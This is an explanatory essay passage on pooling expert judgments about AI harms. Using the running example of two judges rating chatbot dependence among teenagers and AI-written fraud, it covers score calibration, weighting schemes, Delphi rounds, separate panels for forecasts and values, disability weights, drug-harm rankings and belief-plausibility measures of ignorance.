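The first question is factual and the second is mainly about values. A regulator who combined the majority answers to those two questions would restrict the chatbots, while one who counted votes on the conclusion would not. The same problem arises with Ana and Ben's numbers, because the result depends on whether the organisers combine the parts of each judgment or the whole judgments. Martini and Sprenger point out that organisers might have good reasons to give some questions priority, but those reasons have to come from outside the votes.

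### Whether one judge's 8 is another's 8

Average severity scores never rank harms in a cycle, because numbers can always be put in order. Averaging avoids Arrow's result by using how much worse one harm is than another, which a ranking leaves out. But this works only if a given score means the same thing for every judge.

Ana rated harm A at 2 and harm B at 4, and Ben rated them 8 and 4. The average is 5 for A and 4 for B, so A looks more severe. Now suppose Ana never goes above 4 for anything short of mass death, and her scores would be two and a half times as high on Ben's scale. Converted to his scale, her scores are 5 for A and 10 for B. The averages become 6.5 and 7, so B looks more severe.

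We can't tell from Ana's choices which version is right. Someone who ranks options by expected utility makes the same choices if we multiply all her utilities by the same positive number. The organisers could ask her to choose between any number of gambles and learn exactly how much worse she thinks harm B is than harm A, but still not know how her unit compares with Ben's. A judge who always scores one point high distorts average severities less, because she raises the scores of both harms equally.

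Organisers could stretch each judge's scores so that the mildest harm on the list gets 0 and the worst gets 10. This gives every judge the same range, but it assumes that everyone sees the same gap between the mildest harm and the worst. A judge who thinks all the harms are almost equally bad, and scores them between 7 and 8, would have as much influence as one who thinks the worst is a hundred times as bad as the mildest. The result also depends on which harms are on the list. Adding an engineered pandemic would bring everyone's scores for harms A and B closer together, and more for some judges than for others.

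A severity rubric fixes what each number means, but only by replacing the judges' values with those of its designers. Most panels that average free ratings assume that people with similar backgrounds use the scale in similar ways. That assumption may be good enough when one harm leads by several points, but a lead of half a point, like the one in Ana's rescaled scores, is too small to rely on.

### Equal weighting as a vote

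When judges hold different values, an equally weighted average works much like a vote in which judges can also express how strongly they feel, and the voters are whoever the organisers recruited. Suppose 20 judges all give harm B a severity of 4, but 14 give harm A a 2, as Ana does, and six give it an 8, as Ben does. Harm A then averages 3.8 and ranks below harm B. If one of the 14 declines the invitation and someone who agrees with Ben takes their place, harm A averages 4.1 and ranks above harm B.

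Judges can also gain influence by exaggerating. If three of the six Bens on the first panel wrote 10 instead of 8, harm A would again average 4.1. The median would stay at 2 whatever the Bens wrote, but it would also stay at 2 if their strong views were sincere.

The best argument for equal weights comes from Harsanyi. The forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes a passage about someone who chooses impartially, as if they had an equal chance of being any person in the situation. Their expected utility is the plain average of everyone's utilities, so everyone's interests count equally.

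This is a strong argument for counting affected people equally, but it gives less support to averaging a panel's severity scores. Harsanyi's average covers everyone in the situation, whereas a panel may include none of the people who would suffer the harm. His average also measures how well things go for each person, whereas Ana, when she rates a teenager's lost year, is giving an opinion about someone else's life. The argument best supports averaging scores if the organisers choose judges at random from the people affected and ask each judge how bad the harm would be for them personally. The case for equal weights on an expert panel is more modest. The organisers have no good reason to prefer one judge's values, and equal weights keep them from choosing a favourite after seeing the answers.

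### Performance weights and whose values count

Seed questions can't test valuations. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler argue that tastes can't be wrong, whereas incompatible beliefs mean that someone may be mistaken. Applying performance weights to a whole severity score therefore gives more influence to the values of judges who are better at predicting facts. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree only about values, and Ana earns 90% of the weight by predicting fraud losses well. The panel's severity score for harm A is then 2.6. If Ben had earned the 90% instead, the score would be 7.4, even though the teenagers lose the same year in both cases.

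With 90% of the weight on Ana, the pooled score for harm A is about 1.9, so the panel ranks harm B above harm A, as the judges all do. Equal weighting loses this shared ranking, but the unequal weights preserve it only by making Ana nearly the dictator in the theorems.

A defence can start from Martini and Sprenger's distinction between pooling to find the truth and pooling to reach a result that is fair or acceptable to the group. People usually rule out a dictator for the second purpose, but might accept one for the first if that person is by far the most competent. A severity score is partly a forecast and partly a value judgment. If five of the six points between Ana and Ben came from different forecasts and only one from different values, raising Ana's weight from 50% to 90% would shift the valuation part by just 0.4 points. That shift could be worth accepting for a much better forecast.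 If the proportions were reversed, the same change in weight would shift the valuation part by two points, for a much smaller gain in the forecast.

The defence fails when organisers don't know how much of the gap comes from disagreement about facts, as is usual when each judge has given a single score. It also requires seed questions that test the relevant forecasts, and questions about fraud losses don't do that for harm A.

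### What Delphi rounds can do for values

Delphi is the only one of the three methods that lets judges read each other's moral arguments. Suppose Ana moves from 2 to 4 between rounds and Ben moves from 8 to 6. The mean is still 5, but the gap has shrunk from six points to two. Ana may have read Ben's reasons and realised that she had treated friendships at fifteen as easy to replace, or she may have conformed or compromised without changing her values.

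If a panel has to recommend one policy, a compromise figure that both judges can accept may be more useful than one that either would reject. But the organisers should call it a settlement, because a reader who sees 4 and 6 would otherwise conclude that Ana and Ben now hold similar values, and would wrongly expect them to agree about the next harm.

The best defence of Delphi is that people often haven't worked out their values before someone asks. A good argument can reveal a consideration they had missed or an inconsistency in their views. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, one expert argued against making affected people responsible for AI risks, because these people lack the power to reduce the risks and blaming them could add to the harm. Another compared AI developers to social media platforms, which the expert thought deserve more blame for misinformation than the individuals who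 share it. Either comment could reasonably change how another judge assigns responsibility, even though neither contains new data.

Such arguments won't always produce agreement. Saeri and colleagues say that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" the disagreements that remained on their panel, including those about responsibility. For valuations, this is useful, provided the organisers publish the spread and the reasons behind it.

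## Keeping factual estimates and valuations apart

A Delphi panel can reveal that its members hold different values, but each member's severity score still mixes their values with their forecast. Organisers can instead split the work between two panels. One estimates how likely a harm is and what it would do to people, and the other judges how bad those consequences would be. The organisers then combine the answers and publish every part of the calculation.

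### Two panels and one calculation

For harm A, teenagers' dependence on a chatbot, the process could work like this:

1. Members of both panels agree on which outcomes to cover and over what period.
2. The first panel, whose members know about adolescents or chatbots, estimates the likelihood and the consequences. It states the consequences in ordinary units, such as the number of teenagers affected, the months each goes without seeing friends, and the share still isolated two years later.
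3. The second panel, which includes people exposed to the harm, reads a description of those consequences and values them.
4. The organisers multiply the pooled likelihood by the severity that the second panel's values imply.

The organisers shouldn't tell the second panel how likely the harm is. Someone who thinks a harm will probably never happen may rate it as less serious, and its low likelihood would then count twice.

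The first panel's answers are forecasts, so organisers can test its members with seed questions and weight them by performance. A survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026 resembles this half of the design. It asked forecasters, for example, how likely leading economies were to slide into authoritarianism, and many of its questions assumed a particular speed of AI progress. Comparing the answers for different speeds gives a partial estimate of how much risk comes from rapid progress.

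Suppose the first panel pools Ana's 0.8 and Ben's 0.2 into a likelihood of 0.5 for harm A, and expects the harm to be a year of withdrawal from friends followed by recovery. Ana and Ben both accept that description, but Ana still rates its severity at 2 and Ben at 8. Harm B, AI-written savings fraud, still has a likelihood of 0.5 and a severity of 4.

| Whose values | Harm A | Harm B | Greater risk |
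|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | B |
| Ben's | 0.5 × 8 = 4.0 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | A |

The ranking now visibly depends on values, which the averaged score of 2.5 for harm A concealed.

Keeping the parts separate also shows whether more research could lead the judges to agree. If a study showed that the likelihood of harm A was below 25%, both judges would put harm B first. But no study of harm A's likelihood could make both put harm A first, because Ana would do so only if harm A were more than twice as likely as harm B, which would require a probability above 100%.

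### Asking people for valuations

Scores on a ten-point scale are a poor record of what people value, because two judges can use the scale differently. Three techniques replace the scores with comparisons.

In a *paired comparison*, people read about two outcomes and choose the worse one. Analysts usually assume that people divide more evenly when two outcomes are closer in severity. A probit model turns that assumption into a formula:

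share who choose X as worse = Φ(severity of X − severity of Y)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 69% choose X as worse, X is half a unit worse than Y, and if 84% do, X is a full unit worse. The questions are easy to answer, but the distances come entirely from how often people disagree or waver. The units have no fixed meaning until the organisers link them to an outcome such as death.

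In a *person trade-off*, you judge how many people you would have to spare from one harm to do as much good as sparing 100 people from another. Ana might say that sparing 200 teenagers from a lost year is as good as sparing 100 people from losing £5,000 in savings to fraud. Ben might say that 50 teenagers would be enough. A lost year is then half as bad as the fraud for Ana and twice as bad for Ben. These ratios match their original scores if each harm affects the same number of people.

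People may answer differently about strangers than about themselves, though. *QALYs, Person Trade-Offs, and the Pareto Principle* shows that health measures built on person trade-offs generally violate the Pareto principle. Suppose everyone would rather have nine healthy years than ten years with a certain illness. Suppose they also think that giving one stranger an extra healthy year does as much good as curing 100 strangers of the illness for a year. This makes a year with the illness worth 0.99 of a healthy year. Ten years with the illness therefore score 9.9, while the nine healthy years that everyone prefers score only 9.

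*Swing weighting* suits harms with several consequences. Ben imagines a person who has lost nothing, then compares two changes: from zero to twelve months without friends, and from no financial loss to a loss of £5,000. He thinks the year without friends is worse, so he gives it 100 points and the financial loss 50, which makes the weights two thirds and one third. These weights apply only to those ranges. If the financial loss could reach £50,000, Ben might give it 100 points and the year without friends 40. Asking him only whether friendship matters more than money would leave out how much of each is at stake, and his answer depends on that.

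### Disability weights

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much healthy life people lose to illness and injury, already separates the two kinds of judgment. Epidemiologists estimate how many people have each condition. Other people's judgments supply its *disability weight*, a number from 0 (full health) to 1 (as great a loss of health as death). The study measures the total loss in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs):

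DALYs in a year = years of life lost to early deaths + (people living with the condition × disability weight)

The weights have changed more than once. Public health experts assigned the first set in the early 1990s using six broad classes of disability (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*). For the 1996 revision, ten health experts valued 483 conditions, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. They used person trade-offs, one form of which compared extending healthy people's lives with extending disabled people's lives. Critics objected to the method and to letting so few professionals decide for the world.

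For the 2010 revision, researchers asked the public instead. Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the US, and another 16,328 online. Participants read short, plain descriptions of two people and chose the healthier. The researchers analysed 379,492 of these choices with a probit model and produced weights for 220 health states. To place the results on the scale from 0 to 1, they asked some online participants to compare programmes that saved lives with programmes that prevented illness.

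| Condition | Earlier weight | 2010 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Infertility | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Untreated epilepsy | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Acute low back pain | 0.06 | 0.27 |

A million people living with blindness for a year accounted for 600,000 DALYs under the earlier weight and about 200,000 under the new one. Because the study keeps its weights separate from its counts, a reader can tell that the drop came from the new weight rather than from any change in people's eyesight.

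Salomon and colleagues found that people in very different places gave similar answers. Each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. These figures are somewhat inflated because the pool included each survey. But the online survey, where 93% of participants had higher education, still correlated at 0.89 with the Tanzanian one, where 35% had no schooling.

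This is good evidence that populations rank illnesses similarly on average. It doesn't show that individuals agree, because two countries can have the same average even if people within each one disagree widely. It also doesn't show that countries agree about how bad illness is compared with death, because the household surveys didn't include that comparison. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, which repeated the exercise in four European countries, notes that the significance of the original finding is disputed.

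The narrow question probably helped produce the agreement. The 2010 survey asked who was healthier, not whose life was going better, and a blind person can be in excellent health. Turner and colleagues report criticism that the weights therefore undervalue permanent disabilities. Some of the weights are hard to accept as measures of how much a condition matters. For example, living with a treated spinal cord injury below the neck has a weight of 0.047, barely more than the 0.040 for a tension headache.

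The choice of judges is also disputed. Salomon and colleagues explain that health professionals know many conditions and can compare them, while patients know their own condition best but may have adapted to it. Members of the public have a democratic claim to decide how a health service spends its money. *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort* (Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues, 2016) offers an alternative to panels by basing weights on what 29,770 injured people reported about their own health.

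Organisers could use these weights for part of harm A. If the first panel expected 10,000 teenagers to have a moderate depressive episode lasting six months, the weight of 0.406 would give 2,030 DALYs. But DALYs don't count a year without friends or an emptied savings account unless it makes the person ill. The second panel would still have to value most of what Ana and Ben disagree about.

### Ranking drugs by harm

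*Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) describes a one-day workshop held by a committee of drug specialists that Nutt had founded. The specialists ranked 20 drugs by harms as different as deaths, crime and family breakdown. They scored each drug on 16 criteria, nine for harm to users and seven for harm to others. On each criterion, the most harmful drug got 100 and the rest got scores in proportion. The group then used swing weighting to weight the criteria, asking how big the difference between 0 and 100 was on each one and how much they cared about that difference.

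| Drug | Weighted harm to users | Weighted harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |

Alcohol ranked first because of its harm to others, a category that carried 54% of the weight. Someone who thinks the state should worry less about risks that adults choose for themselves might give harm to others more weight, which would increase alcohol's lead. Someone who cares mainly about users would have to give harm to users almost 70% of the weight for crack to overtake alcohol. Alcohol therefore stays first across a wide range of values, but the order of heroin and crack, which scored one point apart, does not hold across that range.

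The scores are more open to criticism. Many of the harms depend on how many people use a drug, what it costs and whether it is legal. Alcohol's high total doesn't show that a person who switched from heroin to alcohol would be worse off, or that banning alcohol would help. The same specialists supplied both the scores and the weights, so a member who thought governments were too relaxed about alcohol could have raised its total through both.

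van Amsterdam, Nutt and colleagues, in *European rating of drug harms*, repeated the exercise with 40 experts from 21 EU countries and again found alcohol, heroin and crack at the top. That makes it less likely that the result reflected the quirks of one small group. But Nutt and Phillips also worked on the second study, and both panels consisted of drug specialists. Neither study shows how drug users or their families would have set the weights.

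### When the valuations still differ

Testing different weights is the easiest way to start, because it may show that the disagreement makes no difference. In Ana and Ben's case, the weights do affect which harm ranks as more severe. If the organisers give Ben's severity scores a weight of *w* and Ana's a weight of 1 − *w*, harm A has a severity of 2 + 6*w*, which exceeds harm B's 4 when *w* is more than a third. If Ana and Ben each spoke for a group, the organisers would have to decide whether Ben's group deserved more than a third of the influence. If both harms called for the same inexpensive safeguard, the organisers could recommend it without settling the weights.

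When the decision does depend on values, the organisers can report one result for each value position. The World Health Organization does something similar in its 2021 guidance on cost-effectiveness. Turner and colleagues explain that experts disagree on whether to discount future health, so the WHO asks for two sets of results, one that discounts it by 3% a year and one that doesn't discount it. The difference can be large, since with a 3% discount rate, a year of health gained twenty years from now counts for only 55% of one gained now. Two results are easy to read, but if a panel held thirty different sets of values, the organisers would have to group them, and they could do so in more than one way.

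Reporting separate results leaves the decision to someone else. A vote produces a decision, but a majority that barely cares can outvote a minority with much at stake, and with three or more options the order of the votes can determine the winner. Bargaining takes account of how strongly people feel. Ben might accept a smaller budget for protecting teenagers if it paid for the measure he cares about most, and Ana might agree because most of the money would still go to fighting fraud. But the result depends on how much each side would lose if the talks failed. A chatbot company that is happy with the current rules would lose nothing, and dependent teenagers may not take part in the talks at all.

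A limit on the harm to any one group protects people who would lose both a vote and a negotiation. A regulator could rule, for example, that no companion chatbot may leave more than one in 200 of its teenage users isolated two years later, however much other users enjoy it. The regulator then doesn't have to decide how many adults' enjoyment would make up for one teenager's isolation, but it still has to choose the limit. A strict limit could leave many people much worse off to protect a few from a small harm, so limits make the most sense for harms that are severe and hard to reverse.

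The last option is to give the forecasts and the range of valuations to a body that answers to the public, such as a legislature or a regulator that a legislature oversees. Its members may choose no more wisely than the panel would, but they have to give reasons, and voters or courts can overrule them, which isn't possible with a panel that has finished its work. For a decision that affects millions of people, this is better than letting the organisers settle a value disagreement by choosing a formula. The body should see the separate results before any average, because whoever chooses the averaging formula makes much of the decision.

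### Stating how little the panel knows

A likelihood of 0.5 can mean that the first panel has good evidence of an even chance, or that it has hardly any evidence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests a way to distinguish the two. If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, the share among the sides you have seen. But you know of only one star on the six sides, so your *Belief* in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its *Plausibility* is 4/6, and the gap between the two figures comes from not knowing what is on the other three sides.

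For a catastrophe, Lohn divides an expert's view into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Then:

Belief = *C*

Plausibility = *C* + *I*

probability = *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*)

Two experts can both give a probability of 25% when one claims to know a great deal (*C* = 0.25, *N* = 0.75) and the other almost nothing (*C* = 0.001, *N* = 0.003). Lohn points out that the sceptics and the worried participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, even though they started from probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. They would then have disagreed only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they didn't know. Judging from their arguments, they seem to have disagreed about the evidence for it too, but nobody asked them for these figures.

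Lohn therefore recommends keeping the usual question about probability and adding two more, on how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. Guessing those two answers from a probability works badly. For example, if two experts put their confidence in a catastrophe at 15% and 20%, the combined result depends on what they meant by the remaining 85% and 80%.

| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Combination rule | Belief | Plausibility |
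|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts only 30% reliable | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Both rules multiply the experts' figures. In the second and third rows, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, which Yager's rule counts as ignorance. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other weights by their total, 0.71, so Belief becomes 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 0.042.

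That figure is lower than either expert's own because the rule in effect starts from even odds and treats both answers as evidence against a catastrophe. Even odds are a strange starting point for an event that most people would consider unlikely from the outset. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests a version of the logarithmic pool, which would lower the Belief for the two partly reliable experts from 0.078 to 0.052.

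Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange and varied results, and that experts may be worse at judging Belief and Plausibility than at judging probability, which they have practised more. The two extra questions are still worth asking because they take little effort and organisers can publish the answers without combining them.

They would also help with Ana and Ben. Suppose the first panel has *C* = 0.2, *N* = 0.2 and *I* = 0.6 for harm A, which gives the same probability of 0.5 as before. Using Belief and Plausibility as the lowest and highest likelihoods (a shortcut that Lohn warns can fail when experts conflict), harm A scores between 0.4 and 1.6 on Ana's values and between 1.6 and 6.4 on Ben's. If harm B stays at 2.0, Ana ranks harm B first across the whole range, so the panel's ignorance doesn't affect her ranking. Ben would rank harm B first at the low end of his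 range and harm A first at the high end, so he must decide whether to act on what the panel knows or on what it can't rule out. That decision depends on how cautious he wants to be, so it belongs with the valuations.

### How far facts and values can be separated

Some critics will say that nobody can achieve the separation the two-panel design is meant to provide. The first panel has to decide which teenagers count as dependent, and because of inductive risk, such decisions can involve values. Values also enter earlier, when someone chooses which outcomes to ask about. *Dark Speculation (2025)* argues that for the most advanced AI, "even the relevant events cannot be fully enumerated". People have to imagine a catastrophe before they can assign it a loss or a probability, and they are more likely to imagine the ones they already fear.

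Time spans have the same problem. A five-year forecast for a fifteen-year-old leaves out everything after age twenty, which favours judges who expect the damage to appear quickly or who care less about lasting effects. Before 2010, the Global Burden of Disease study discounted future years and gave less weight to years lived in youth and old age. Readers could easily have mistaken the totals for simple counts of lost health.

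Even a plain description can imply a judgment. Salomon and colleagues suspect that their weights for drug dependence came out too high because the descriptions mentioned drugs, which may have led some people to judge the behaviour instead of the person's health. The second panel might react in the same way to a teenager described as "addicted to a chatbot". It would be safer to write that she talks to it for three hours a night and has stopped seeing her friends.

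The critics are right that the separation can't be complete, but organisers can reduce the problem. The second panel can propose outcomes before the first panel estimates anything, so that people who care about different things help to write the list. The organisers can run the calculation over five years and over twenty, and give half the second panel a different description of the outcomes. If the ranking changes, they should publish both versions. These checks can't show how outcomes that nobody thought of would affect the ranking.

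Even partial separation lets people challenge the main forecasts and valuations one at a time. If the second panel has valued one, six and twelve months without friends, and a new survey finds that most dependent teenagers recover within six months, the organisers can update the forecast without asking anyone to reconsider their values. A parents' group that rejects the valuations can substitute its own and keep the forecasts.
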